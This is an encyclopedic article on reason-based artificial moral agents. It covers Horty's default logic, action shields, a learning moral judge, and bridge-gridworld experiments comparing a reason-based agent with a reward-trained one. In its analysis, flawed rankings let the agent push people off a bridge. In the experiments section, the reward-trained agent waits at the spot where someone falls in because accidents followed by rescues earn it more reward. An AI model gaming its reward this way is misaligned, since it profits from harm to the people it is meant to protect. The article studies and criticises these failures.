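# Reason-Sensitive Artificial Moral Agents: Filtering a Learning Agent's Actions by Normative Reasons

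## Normative reasons, default logic and earlier moral agents, up to 2022

A reason-sensitive artificial moral agent is a computer program that learns a task by trial and error but may choose only actions that its moral reasons permit. It belongs to machine ethics, the field of building artificial agents that behave in morally acceptable ways. Kevin Baum, Lisa Dargasz and three colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence proposed the design in 2024. Dargasz built and tested a version in 2025, and the group extended the idea to language models in 2026. Most of its parts predate the proposal, and its central logic comes from the philosopher John Horty.

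### The bridge world

All of the group's work with learning agents takes place in one small grid. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes two shores separated by water and connected by a single narrow bridge. The agent starts on a random field of the northern shore and has to bring a package to a field on the southern shore as fast as possible. People wander about the map and can fall off the bridge. If the agent steps onto an occupied bridge field, it knocks the person there into the water. Anyone in the water drowns after a certain time unless the agent helps. At each step the agent can move one field north, south, east or west, stand idle, or pull a person out of an adjacent water field.

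The right action is usually fairly obvious. If somebody is drowning, the agent should abandon its delivery and rescue them. If somebody is on the bridge, it should wait on the shore until they have crossed. But if the person on the bridge blocks the way to the person in the water, the agent cannot meet both requirements. Baum and colleagues call this a moral dilemma in the weak sense that two moral requirements conflict, and they leave open whether one of the options is in fact right.

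Dargasz (2025) points out in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* that intuitions about the case depend on how likely the push is, how much harm the fall would do, and whether there is still time to wait and then rescue. The agent's moral description of the scene includes none of these details. It consists of two statements, "a person is on the bridge" and "a person is drowning", each true or false.

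### Rewards, labels and shields

Reinforcement learning is the standard way to train an agent for a task like the delivery. The world is in some state, the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state (possibly with some randomness), and the agent receives a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, which is the sum

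$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that come late.

Dargasz first models the delivery without any people. The state is the agent's position, the reward is 1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A delivery on step 20 is worth 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83, and a delivery on step 30 about 0.75. The agent hurries only because of this difference and learns from nothing else, so if people appear on the bridge, an agent trained on this reward has no incentive to step around them.

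The group adds moral information with a labelling function, which assigns to each state the morally relevant propositions true in it: B if a person is on the bridge, D if a person is drowning. The agent does not have to work out these facts from what it observes, which is a large simplification.

Shielding comes from a neighbouring field, safe reinforcement learning, which tries to keep agents out of harmful states. A shield filters an agent's actions. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it with a safe default if it is unsafe. In one variant, the agent provides a ranked list of actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

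Safe reinforcement learning often uses costs and limits, and Dargasz applies this approach to the bridge example. Pushing a person into the water and a drowning each have a cost of 1, with a separate limit for each. If both limits are zero, the dilemma may leave the agent with no permissible action. Raising the limit on drownings to 1 allows the agent to act, but this choice of parameter also settles the dilemma in favour of the person on the bridge.

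A shield also cannot enforce a duty to do something eventually when there is no deadline. Shields enforce safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and any violation of such a property shows up after finitely many steps. Suppose the people in the water cannot climb out but never drown either. The agent still ought to fetch them at some point, but however long it has delayed, it could still fetch them later, so there is no step at which a shield could intervene. Computer scientists call the requirement that something good eventually happens a liveness property, and Dargasz concludes that duties of this form need more than safe reinforcement learning.

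### What counts as a reason

The 2024 design takes its moral content from the philosophy of reasons. In *Normative Reasoning for AI*, a report on a 2023 seminar, Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues give the usual definition, from the philosopher Aleks Knoks, that a normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of or against an action or attitude. A motivating reason is the consideration on which somebody actually acts. Suppose a bystander dives in after a drowning person because a camera crew is filming. The normative reason to dive is that a person is drowning, whether or not the bystander cares, but the bystander's motivating reason is the camera crew. Someone acts for the right reason when the two coincide. It is doubtful how far this carries over to a program, and Dargasz grants that artificial agents have no motives in the human sense.

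A reason can also be outweighed. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, describe the common picture of a pair of scales, with the reasons for an action in one pan and the reasons against it in the other. The action is obligatory if the reasons for it weigh more, forbidden if the reasons against it weigh more, and optional if the pans balance. On this picture, an outweighed reason keeps its force, so the person on the bridge still has a claim not to end up in the river even if the rescue matters more.

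Dargasz lists four kinds of answer to the question of what makes a fact a reason to act, such as the fact that someone is drowning. The first says that reasons are the facts that it is appropriate to consider when deliberating. The second says that they are the facts that determine whether an action is obligatory, permissible or forbidden. The third ties reasons to ends, so the drowning is a reason for a rescue because the rescue serves something good, here a life. The fourth, which Dargasz labels "reasons first", says that no informative answer exists. Philosophers often use that label for a broader thesis, that everything normative reduces to reasons. Broome, in *Reason fundamentalism and what is wrong with it*, calls this thesis a dogma and argues that reasons are not the fundamental element of normativity.

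Dargasz takes the variety of answers to show that one can reason from normative reasons without first settling on a true ethical theory. This seems about half right, because the format of normative reasons is neutral between theories, but a list of reasons for a particular robot, or a ranking of them, is not. Alcaraz and colleagues point out that most ethical theories fit the format, but add that the theories then disagree mainly about which facts are reasons. An act utilitarian counts the consequences of an act and weighs them by their severity, while the philosopher W. D. Ross recognised seven types of reason, some of which have little to do with consequences.

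### Horty's default logic

Horty asked instead how reasons support conclusions. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), he answered that reasons are the premises of default rules. A default rule X → Y allows a step from X to Y that other information can block. For example, the rule that birds fly supports the conclusion that Tweety, a bird, flies. But if Tweety is also a penguin, the stronger rule that penguins don't fly blocks that conclusion.

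A fixed priority default theory has three components: a set W of plain facts, a set 𝒟 of default rules, and a partial order < on the rules, where δ < δ′ means δ′ has the higher priority. A scenario S is any subset of the rules, which we can think of as the rules a reasoner accepts as good enough to act on. In the lecture slides *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty uses four definitions to identify the right subset.

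- A rule is triggered in S if its premise follows from W together with the conclusions of the rules in S.
- A rule is conflicted in S if the negation of its conclusion follows from W together with the conclusions of the rules in S.
- A rule is defeated in S if some triggered rule has higher priority and a conclusion that contradicts its own.
- A rule is binding in S if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

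A proper scenario, to a first approximation, is one that reproduces itself:

$$S = \mathit{Binding}(S)$$

Somebody who accepts exactly these rules finds that exactly these rules bind them.

In the bridge dilemma, the wait rule goes from B (a person is on the bridge) to waiting, and the higher-priority rescue rule goes from D (a person is drowning) to rescuing. W contains B, D and the statement that the agent cannot both wait and rescue. "Rescue" and "wait" do not contradict each other by themselves, so the rescue rule can defeat the wait rule only if the test for contradiction also draws on W. Baum and colleagues define defeat this way, while the definition in Horty's slides uses only the two conclusions.

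With two rules there are four subsets to check. Both premises are facts, so both rules are triggered every time.

| Rules accepted | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Wait | Rescue | No |
| Wait | Rescue | Wait | None | No |
| Rescue | Wait | Wait | Rescue | Yes |
| Both | Both | Wait | None | No |

Accepting neither rule leaves out a binding one. Accepting only the wait rule fails because the rescue rule defeats it. Accepting both yields a contradiction, which entails everything, including the negation of each rule's conclusion. Only the set containing just the rescue rule equals its binding set, so the agent ought to rescue.

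In the second row, the rescue rule defeats the wait rule because it is triggered, even though the reasoner has not accepted it. Dargasz's formula captures this, but the accompanying sentence describes a rule as defeated when S contains a defeater. Taken literally, that would make the wait rule alone a proper scenario too, so the ranking would no longer decide between the two rules.

Equating proper scenarios with self-reproducing ones is only a first approximation. Horty calls self-reproducing scenarios stable, and he does not quite equate stable with proper. Suppose the only rule is A → A and there are no facts. If the reasoner accepts the rule, it triggers itself, so the scenario is stable even though nothing supports A. Other theories have no proper scenario, such as one where a rule yields A and a stronger rule goes from A to not-A. Both problems require a rule whose conclusion also serves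 as a premise. In the bridge world, premises are facts about people and conclusions are things to do, so neither problem arises, and the simpler definition that Baum and colleagues and Dargasz use does no harm there.

The logic is cruder than the scales because it ranks rules. Only a single rule can defeat another, so a dozen lesser reasons cannot add up to beat one that ranks above each of them. The ranking is also the same in every situation. Horty's slides later relax this by deriving priorities from rules and by letting one rule exclude another without outranking it. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a father, Colin, is deciding whether to send his son to a private school after promising to consider only his son's interests. The damage to public education is a good reason against it, but the promise excludes that reason from the decision. The bridge agents use only the fixed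 ranking.

### Some extension or every extension

Without the ranking, the wait rule alone is a proper scenario, and so is the rescue rule alone. The stock example in the literature has the same structure. Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, and by default Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not. *Reasons as Defaults*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that if the Quaker rule has priority, the only conclusion is that Nixon is a pacifist. Without a priority there are two extensions, where an extension is everything that follows from W and the conclusions of one proper scenario.

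The book gives two accounts of what the agent ought to do then. On the conflict account, the agent ought to do Y if Y belongs to at least one extension, and on the disjunctive account, if Y belongs to every extension. The slides contain the same two options without these names, and for practical questions they apply "ought" to anything that at least one extension contains.

In the unranked bridge case, the conflict account leaves the conflict unresolved. It yields an obligation to wait and an obligation to rescue, but no obligation to do both, since no extension contains both. The disjunctive account yields neither obligation separately, only an obligation to wait or rescue, because that disjunction is true in both extensions.

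Baum and colleagues swap the definitions of the two accounts, using "each" extension for the conflict account and "any" for the disjunctive one, and Dargasz repeats this. Reading "any" as "every" doesn't fix the wording, because the two accounts would then be identical. It looks like only a slip in the write-up. The 2024 paper says it adopts the disjunctive account, and its later formula for the agent's overall obligation is a disjunction over the proper scenarios, which matches Horty's disjunctive account. When the rescue rule has priority, there is only one extension, so the accounts agree anyway.

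Another option in Horty's slides is to pick a proper scenario arbitrarily. Horty finds this sensible, but hard to turn into a rule for which conclusions follow from which premises. That difficulty is acceptable for a robot that has to act on the next step, and the 2024 design does pick a scenario at random.

### Moral rewards and rule books

Other researchers had already tried to make reinforcement learning agents behave. The most popular method leaves the learning machinery alone and changes the reward, and Dargasz describes a careful version of it by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues from 2021. Their agent has one reward for its task and a separate moral reward. The moral part is the sum of a penalty for violating requirements and a bonus for praiseworthy acts. Their algorithm then looks for a weight w such that every policy that is optimal for

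$$R_{\text{task}} + w\,(R_{\text{penalty}} + R_{\text{bonus}})$$

also collects the most moral reward possible. It takes the smallest such weight, so as to interfere with the learning as little as it can. After that, any standard training method will do, and the guarantee holds to the extent that training gets close enough to the optimum.

The earlier delivery figures illustrate this. Suppose the agent could deliver on step 20 by pushing someone off the bridge, or on step 30 by waiting. Pushing gains about 0.08. If a push carries a moral penalty of 1, a weight of 0.1 is enough to make waiting the better policy.

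The dilemma is harder because its resolution is implicit in the numerical values. Dargasz suggests −1 for a push and +1 once everyone is out of the water as an intuitively plausible choice. Suppose that the person will drown if the agent waits. To save them, the agent must push first and rescue later. Discounting shrinks the later reward, so the moral total is slightly below zero, while standing still scores zero. The agent therefore lets the person drown because of a discount factor that nobody chose with this question in mind. A designer can fix this by raising the bonus, but somebody must first notice the problem, which is not obvious from the reward function.

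Emery Neufeld and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2021 and 2022 with what they call a normative supervisor. The designers write a set of norms in a defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligation, permission and prohibition whose rules allow exceptions. While the agent runs, a theorem prover works out its overall obligations from the norms and the current facts, and the supervisor blocks actions that violate them. Dargasz classes the supervisor as a post-shield. In the bridge example, the norms would include rules much like the wait rule and the rescue rule, and the designers could rank them. The ranking would show why the agent acted as it did, which the reward function does not. The drawback, which Alcaraz and colleagues describe as the general weakness of top-down systems, is that people must encode the moral information by hand and foresee how context might matter. The 2024 paper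 claims to improve on both the reward method and the supervisor, and its agent is structurally much closer to the supervisor.

### Learning priorities from cases

In 2022, Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed that a machine could build up its normative knowledge as common-law courts do, one decision at a time, so that nobody has to write all its rules in advance. In the seminar report that Ciabattoni and colleagues edited, Canavotto describes the resulting body of norms as "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances", and discusses a robot childminder as a possible application.

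Horty's reason model of precedent underlies this work. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) states it concisely. Each factor in a dispute favours either the plaintiff or the defendant. A precedent records the factors present, the outcome, and the reason, which consists of the factors favouring the winning side that the judge considered sufficient for the outcome despite the opposing factors.

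In one of the paper's examples, two factors favour the plaintiff, π₁ and π₃, and two favour the defendant, δ₁ and δ₃. The plaintiff wins, and the judge gives π₁ as the reason. The decision ranks π₁ above δ₁ and δ₃ taken together, and later courts must respect that ranking. If π₁ comes up again and the defendant has nothing beyond δ₁ and δ₃, the plaintiff must win, even without π₃, because the first judge did not rely on it. If the defendant brings a new factor, δ₂, the court may decide either way, and its decision adds to the ranking.

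The order of priorities in this process develops from the cases that happen to come up, so nobody ever writes it down in full, and it doesn't cover conflicts that no one has faced yet. The judge's stated reason matters as much as the outcome. A later court that knew only the verdict could not tell whether π₁ would have been enough without π₃, and so could conclude much less. Baum and colleagues cite Canavotto and Horty as the inspiration for their learning procedure, in which a moral judge likewise has to say what the agent should have done, and why, when it goes wrong.

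## The 2024 proposal: filtering actions by reasons and learning from a moral judge

Baum and colleagues propose an agent that starts with no moral rules. Its reason theory, a set of default rules and a priority order among them, grows only when a moral judge corrects the agent. At each step, the reason-based shield generator applies the theory and removes the actions that would breach an obligation. The 2024 paper presents only the design and leaves testing for later. Its pseudocode assumes the policy for delivering packages is already trained.

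### From labels to a moral shield

The agent first reads the labels of the current state (B for somebody on the bridge, D for somebody drowning). Each of its rules links one label to an action type, which is a morally described course of action like "rescue the person". But the agent can execute only primitive actions, such as moving one field south. Baum and colleagues therefore treat an action type φ as the set of all sequences of primitive actions that would carry it out from the current state s. The first actions of these sequences form the set $\mathcal{T}_1^{\varphi}(s)$.

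Suppose the agent stands at the northern end of the bridge and can reach the drowning person only by crossing it. The set for rescuing contains only moving south. The set for waiting contains the other five actions, even "pull a person out", because waiting here means only staying off the bridge.

The designers must supply these sets for every action type in every state. Baum and colleagues leave methods for the agent to learn them to future work. The choice of sets matters more morally than it seems to. If a designer also counts the sequence "let the person on the bridge cross, then go" as a rescue, standing idle serves both obligations and the dilemma disappears.

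Next, the agent looks for obligations that no single next action can serve together. For each set of rules whose premises are true, it intersects the rules' sets of first steps. If the intersection is empty, it adds to the background information W the statement that it cannot fulfil all of those obligations. In the dilemma, the set containing only "south" and the set of the other five actions do not overlap, so the agent adds to W that it cannot both wait and rescue.

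From W and its reason theory the agent computes the proper scenarios, the sets of rules that reproduce themselves in Horty's sense. If there are several, it picks one at random. Call it S\*. The moral shield is the set of primitive actions that fit every obligation in S\*:

$$\mathbf{S} = \bigcap_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}^*} \mathcal{T}_1^{\mathrm{Conc}(\delta)}(s)$$

Here Conc(δ) is the conclusion of rule δ. The policy chooses from this set and the agent acts.

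The judge then looks at the state the agent was in, its labels and the action. If the agent breached no obligation, the judge reports nothing. Otherwise it reports the obligation the agent should have met and the label that was the reason for it. The agent turns this pair into a default rule, adds the rule if it is new, and ranks it above every rule in S\*.

### One lesson

Baum and colleagues consider a dilemma in which the agent already knows the wait rule and the rescue rule but has no ranking between them, so each rule on its own is a proper scenario. If the agent happens to pick the wait rule, the shield removes "south", and the agent stands idle while the person in the water drowns.

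Afterwards somebody tells the agent that it should have rescued the person, because the person was drowning. In the paper's notation, this report is the pair of "rescue" and D. The agent already has the rescue rule, so it changes only the order, placing that rule above the wait rule. In the next such dilemma, the only proper scenario contains just the rescue rule, and "south" is the only action left.

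If the agent had guessed right the first time, the judge would have had nothing to report and the agent would have learned nothing. It would have kept guessing until it got a dilemma wrong.

Random choice also favours whichever option the agent cannot reverse, because the loop draws a new scenario at every step. If the judge finds both options acceptable and so never intervenes, the agent has a one in two chance of setting out across the bridge at each step while the conflict lasts, and a seven in eight chance of doing so within three steps.

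### What follows from the definitions

The 2024 paper contains no theorems, but its definitions are exact enough to derive the results in this part. The most favourable result is that the shield is never empty. Suppose a proper scenario contained rules with no first step in common. The agent would have recorded in W that it cannot fulfil those obligations together. That record contradicts the rules' conclusions, so every rule would be conflicted and none binding. But a proper scenario must equal its set of binding rules, so this one could not be proper. Dargasz later uses the same argument to prove a related proposition about the 2025 agent.

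The search for proper scenarios takes a lot of computation as written, because the agent tests every subset of its rules at every step, and 20 rules have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. This looks fixable, since the agent could discard every rule whose label is absent before searching. Premises are labels and conclusions are action types, so such a rule can never belong to a proper scenario. If four of the 20 rules apply, 16 subsets remain.

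Duties that the agent cannot fulfil cause more serious trouble. Suppose the rescue rule ranks above the wait rule, somebody is on the bridge, and the person in the water is too far away to reach in time. No sequence of actions amounts to a rescue, so W contains the statement that the agent does not rescue. The rescue rule is therefore conflicted and correctly drops out. But its premise is still true, so it still defeats lower-ranked rules whenever its conclusion together with W contradicts theirs. Since "rescue" already contradicts W, and a contradiction entails the negation of anything, the impossible rescue defeats the duty to wait. The only proper scenario is then the empty one, and the shield lets every action through, including pushing the person off the bridge for the sake of the package. Removing impossible obligations before comparing ranks would solve this.

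The ranking also cannot resolve conflicts that arise only among three obligations jointly. For example, one obligation might permit moving north or east, another moving east or idling, and a third moving north or idling. Any two of them share an action, but no action satisfies all three. Defeat is decided between two rules at a time, so no rule here defeats another, and the agent picks two of the three at random. It drops the top-ranked obligation a third of the time. The judge can report the mistake, but the correction changes nothing because the agent already ranks that rule above the other two.

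Contradictory feedback can put a cycle into the ranking. If one person teaches the agent to put rescuing first and another teaches it to put waiting first, each rule ends up above the other. In the next dilemma each defeats the other, and again only the empty scenario is proper, so the agent is free to do anything. Further corrections do not help, because the update ranks a rule above the accepted rules and the agent has accepted none. (One phrase in the paper suggests that only accepted rules can be defeated. On that reading there is no proper scenario at all, and the algorithm has nothing to pick.)

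Baum and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may be inconsistent but leave the problem for later. For a first implementation, they plan to use an automatic judge that applies a hand-written reason theory, so its feedback is always consistent.

Even that is not quite enough, because a correction ranks the reported rule above every rule the agent had accepted, including those that played no part in the conflict. Suppose the agent also has a rule against running into a child. In one dilemma, a child is playing out of the way. The agent accepts the wait rule and the child rule, and the judge reports that it should have rescued. The rescue rule now ranks above both. Later, a child is standing on the only route to a drowning person, and the agent runs into the child. The judge reports this as wrong, and now the child rule and the rescue rule each rank above the other, even though the judge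 has consistently put the child first. Ranking the reported rule only above the rules it conflicted with in that state would avoid this, and the agent has already computed those conflicts.

The judge also reports only breached obligations, and the update only adds rules and rankings, so the agent can never learn that it has fewer obligations than it thought. If somebody mistakenly teaches it to stop whenever a bird lands on the bridge, nobody can delete that rule. The judge can only get the agent to rank another rule above it in cases where the two conflict.

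The shield also does not make the agent finish a rescue. It allows any action that begins some rescue, then applies the same test at the next step. If the agent can reach the person by an eastern and a western route, it may set off east, turn back, and set off east again, because each of these moves begins a rescue. If the drowning time were fixed and known, this would have to stop, since at some point only the direct route would still count as a rescue. If the drowning time is random, or there is none, the agent may never arrive. An automatic judge would not flag this behavior either, because it applies the same test to single actions. Dargasz later trained a separate policy for rescuing.

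### Internal and external justification

Baum and colleagues leave open what the right thing to do in the dilemma is, and ask only that the agent's actions be justifiable. An action is externally justified if the reasons that actually exist favour it overall, and internally justified if the reasons the agent has favour it overall. An ideal agent has all the relevant reasons, so its actions are justified in both senses.

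The shield can deliver only internal justification, and the abstract of the 2024 paper claims no more than that. Suppose a courier company has taught an agent it owns that delivering a package on time outranks rescuing a drowning person. The agent will walk past the drowning person even though its shield is working correctly. The lateness of a package is a genuine reason, but it should not outweigh the rescue. The agent is still internally justified, because it acts on the reasons and ranking it has.

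Worse teaching may undermine even internal justification as Baum and colleagues define it. If somebody teaches the agent to push people who wear red, then strictly speaking the agent has only a rule and no reason for what it does, because wearing red is not a normative reason to push someone. Internal justification therefore depends on the judge to some degree, and external justification depends on the judge almost entirely. Baum and colleagues themselves say that the agent's actions are justified in both senses if it learns good reasons.

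The group makes the philosophical case for this standard in a companion paper for the 2024 AISoLA conference, *Why Did It Do That? Trustworthy Artificial Agents via Justifiability*. The technical paper draws on it to claim that good normative reasons make a decision justifiable, and to complain that agents trained on moral rewards lack an explicit justification. The complaint has some force, since anybody can read the courier company's ranking in the agent's reason theory and object to it. Dargasz makes much the same point about the later agent, arguing that whether its behaviour is justifiable depends on whether its reasoning is sound, and that people can inspect the reasoning. Being open to inspection is probably the most valuable thing about internal justification here, because it makes a failure of external justification easy to find.

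### Acting for a reason or only in line with it

The title of the 2024 paper refers to acting for the right reasons, while its abstract describes actions that "conform with recognized normative reasons". These are different. A bystander who dives in to rescue someone only because a camera crew is watching conforms with the reason to rescue but does not act for it.

In *Determined by Reasons* (2018), which Baum and colleagues cite, the philosopher Susanne Mantel explains the difference in terms of competence. People act for a normative reason when their action manifests an ability to respond to such reasons. They must be able to notice the relevant fact, be moved by it towards the action it favours, and carry out that action.

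The bridge agent meets this standard only in part. It is given the label that someone is drowning rather than detecting this itself. The policy that picks the next action is directed only at the delivery, and it steps towards the drowning person because the shield allows no other step. If "the agent" means this policy, it merely conforms. If it means the whole system, the case that it meets the standard is stronger, since the label D triggers the rescue rule, the rule narrows what the shield allows, and without D the agent would have done something else.

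That case holds only when the shield changes what the agent does. Suppose somebody is on the bridge, and the fastest delivery route starts with a step west. The shield removes "south", which the policy was not going to choose anyway. The agent's action conforms to its reason to wait, but the reason had no effect on it, just as the law against theft has no effect on a shopper who sees nothing they want.

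Philosophers disagree about whether any such system could do better. Joris Graff argues in *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026) that AI systems do not have moral reasons because they do not share the human "form of life", a phrase from Wittgenstein. Graff also argues that neither of the main accounts of motivating reasons allows us to attribute such reasons to AI systems, and that explaining their outputs by their reasons is therefore misleading. Eva Schmidt, Baum and Timo Speith defend the opposite view in an abstract in Utrecht University's workshop programme *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2026), where they argue that such explanations can faithfully describe what drives a system's outputs. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, including Mantel, had earlier examined whether and how explanations in terms of reasons could fit AI systems.

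For the 2024 agent, faithfulness is the easier part of the dispute to settle, because one can trace the path from D to the missing actions line by line. This is not possible in the same way for a large neural network. Whether the path amounts to having a reason is harder to settle, and for practical purposes it may not need settling. Graff allows that "functionally moral" systems, which respond to morally relevant features without having moral reasons, may be feasible in limited domains. On this view, they lack the skill of seeing which features matter outside those domains. In the bridge world, the labelling function takes the place of that skill.

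Dargasz gives a similar reply. Trustworthiness normally requires competence and willingness grounded in a motive. Machines lack such motives, so Dargasz proposes a weaker notion for them that requires only reliable competence and consistent willingness, and describes the willingness as enforced. That seems a fair account of what a shield provides, though it falls well short of acting for the right reasons.

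### Neutrality between moral theories

Dargasz presents neutrality between moral theories as the approach's main philosophical advantage. Dargasz argues that moral rewards commit a designer to theories that can be restated in terms of consequences, and that a rule-based supervisor commits the designer to deontology, the family of theories that judge acts by rules. On this view, an agent that works with reasons needs no moral theory.

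Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, offer some support for this. The fact that people are dying can explain why it is right to donate to Doctors Without Borders, and this is compatible with either a utilitarian or a Kantian account of why their dying is a reason. So a utilitarian and a Kantian could both teach the bridge agent to rescue people without needing to discuss why.

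But a utilitarian judge, who cares only about how many people come to harm, would find the agent harder to teach than a judge who believes in ranked rules. Suppose that in one dilemma the person in the water can hold on for a long time. The agent rushes across the bridge, and the judge reports that it should have waited. In another, the person is about to go under. The agent waits, as taught, and the judge reports that it should have rescued them. The judge has applied one principle throughout, but the feedback is inconsistent for this algorithm because the labels were B and D both times. The agent now ranks each rule above the other, and this cycle frees it from both duties in every later dilemma. Baum and colleagues' assumption of consistent feedback therefore in effect requires a judge who always resolves the same labels in the same way, as a believer in ranked rules does.

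A designer could add a label for "about to go under" and let a rule with that premise outrank the wait rule. But then something outside the reason theory would have to predict when people will drown, and the weighing of consequences would happen in assigning the labels.

Dargasz concedes much of this in the thesis, acknowledging that a strict ranking invites the charge of fanaticism usually brought against deontology, which is that following a rule whatever happens can end in catastrophe. Dargasz also grants that a framework open to all theories should let the judge decide whether expected consequences count, and that the 2025 agent doesn't straightforwardly allow this. But Dargasz sees a benefit in keeping outcomes out of the reasoning, because the agent's behaviour then can't suddenly flip at a threshold that nobody chose. This is a reasonable aim, but a utilitarian would not accept ignoring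 outcomes to achieve it.

The objection also comes from outside consequentialism. Knoks and Slavkovik criticise a recent reward-based design for fixing the order of its values, since philosophers generally hold that the relative importance of two moral considerations can reverse from one situation to the next. A fixed ranking of default rules has the same limitation. Graff proposes a repair within the same tradition, a "numeric default logic" that attaches numbers to rules and propositions so that several weaker reasons can together outweigh a stronger one. Graff also sketches how a system might learn the numbers by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. However, the numbers would be harder to interpret than a ranking, which would sacrifice some of the transparency that motivated the use of reasons.

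### The comparison with rule-based supervision

If the design is less neutral than claimed, it differs less from the normative supervisor of Neufeld and colleagues. Dargasz compares the two in the thesis section "The Supervisor and the Reasoner". According to Dargasz, the supervisor enforces a deontic theory with rules fixed in advance, and it can only enforce constraints. The reasoning unit instead formalises reasoning from normative reasons, and the agent learns its own rules and can also take on moral tasks such as a rescue.

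The difference in logic is hard to see in the bridge world, where both systems would hold much the same two ranked rules. The capacity for moral tasks belongs mainly to the 2025 agent, which has a separate rescue policy, while the 2024 design, like the supervisor, only filters actions. Baum and colleagues also say their approach "arguably" has an advantage in giving explicit justifications, but the gap has since narrowed. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) builds on a normative supervisor with a solver that can explain its conclusions, so the same system guides the agent and explains its behaviour.

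The one remaining difference, learning from cases, is real if the judge is human. But the first implementation is planned to use an automatic judge, so somebody has to write the full set of rules and priorities beforehand, and the agent then recovers them one mistake at a time. Dargasz admits that this is in tension with the idea of building a moral agent without first deciding what is right.

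## The 2025 implementation and its experiments

The reason-based artificial moral agent (RBAMA), which Dargasz built in 2025, derives its obligations and learns from corrections in the same way as the 2024 design, but carries out its obligations differently. Baum and colleagues treated every obligation as a filter on actions, whereas Dargasz divides obligations into moral constraints, such as not pushing anyone off the bridge, and moral goals, such as rescuing somebody. For a constraint, a shield removes the unsafe actions and the delivery policy picks from the rest. For a goal, a separately trained policy picks the actions instead of the delivery policy until the rescue is over.

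A shield could not replace the rescue policy, because a duty to rescue a stranded person with no set deadline gives the shield no particular step to block. The rescue policy avoids this problem because its training rewards early rescues more than late ones. It should also stop the agent from starting on one route and then switching to another, which the 2024 agent could do.

The rescue policy picks one action in each state, and only that action counts as fulfilling the duty to rescue. The two duties conflict whenever the shield would block that action. This test is stricter than the 2024 one, which accepted the first step of any rescue. Dargasz also defines the duty as rescuing people as quickly as possible, so waiting one step for the bridge to clear can breach it even if the person in the water has plenty of time.

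### Training

The main test uses a 7 by 7 grid with one bridge. One person crosses the bridge, and another walks along the southern shore to a dangerous spot, where they always fall into the water. Anyone in the water drowns after 15 steps, but the agent cannot see this timer.

Dargasz trained three neural networks separately. The delivery and rescue networks each trained for 3,000 episodes with deep Q-learning, a standard method in which a network learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. The third network predicts the risk of pushing somebody. It trained on 30,000 one-step trials with the agent and the people in random positions. In each trial, it had to find the action most likely to push a person off the bridge. The shield blocks any action that this network scores above 0.8. The method assumes that at most one action in any state could push somebody, which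 was true in the test worlds.

A programmed judge then corrected the agent for 100 episodes. The judge had both rules, and it ranked rescuing above not pushing. Dargasz considers this ranking sound, assuming the judge has no information about how long a person can stay afloat or how likely a collision is to knock somebody into the water. By the end, the agent had learned both rules and the ranking.

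### The main test

Across 1,000 test episodes, the agent delivered the package every time. Somebody ended up in the water in 631 episodes, and the agent made 631 rescues. It pushed people off the bridge 44 times, as often as it detected a conflict between its duties.

Dargasz takes the match as evidence that the agent pushes people only when its ranking requires it. The risk predictor's scores support this, since they exceed 0.8 for exactly the moves that take the agent onto an occupied bridge field, although the lowest score among those moves is only 0.813.

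The agent registers a conflict only when the rescue policy picks a step that the shield would block. Because rescuing ranks higher, the agent then takes that step, and every collision in this world knocks somebody in. The numbers of conflicts and pushes therefore have to match if the risk predictor is accurate, so the match does not show that the 44 pushes were unavoidable.

### An agent trained on moral rewards

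Dargasz compared the RBAMA with an agent that learns from moral rewards, based on the algorithm in Rodriguez-Soto's *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*. In the main test world, the smallest weight on the moral rewards that guaranteed ethical behaviour was 0.53 if every episode began in the same state, and 3.56 across all states. The higher figure comes from a state in which the agent is about to deliver the package and has to turn back for people in the water. Dargasz reports training the agent with a weight of 3.45. Unless this is a misprint, the guarantee did not cover the agent in the experiment, because the weight was below the required 3.56.

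Even so, after 30,000 training episodes the agent made 1,000 deliveries in 1,000 test episodes and 874 rescues in the 874 episodes in which somebody fell in, and it never pushed anyone.

The difference between 874 and 631 rescues is less important than it looks, since neither agent missed a rescue. The reward-trained agent had learned where the person on the shore would fall and waited there, while the RBAMA often delivered its package before the fall, which ended the episode. It is also slightly odd to count waiting for an accident as a moral success. The reward-trained agent waited because it earned more reward when an accident was followed by a rescue than when there was no accident.

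The pushes are a more serious difference. The reward-trained agent waited one step for the person on the bridge to move on and still reached the person in the water in time. A push would have reduced its reward by a full point, and the delay reduced it very little.

Dargasz replies that the reward-trained agent has overfitted, meaning it relies on details of its training world that will not hold elsewhere. It has in effect learned the hidden drowning timer and where the accident happens. The RBAMA cannot base its ranking on these details, because the judge who taught it the ranking did not know them.

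The reply is convincing about the place of the accident, because a delivery robot that waits at one spot for somebody to fall in is of little use if people fall in elsewhere. It is much less convincing about waiting to avoid a collision. The exact timer is a detail of this world, but a person in the water can often hold on for one more step in other settings too. The judge's ignorance doesn't favour pushing either, since somebody who doesn't know how long the person in the water has left, or how dangerous a collision would be, has no obvious reason to prefer the collision to a short delay.

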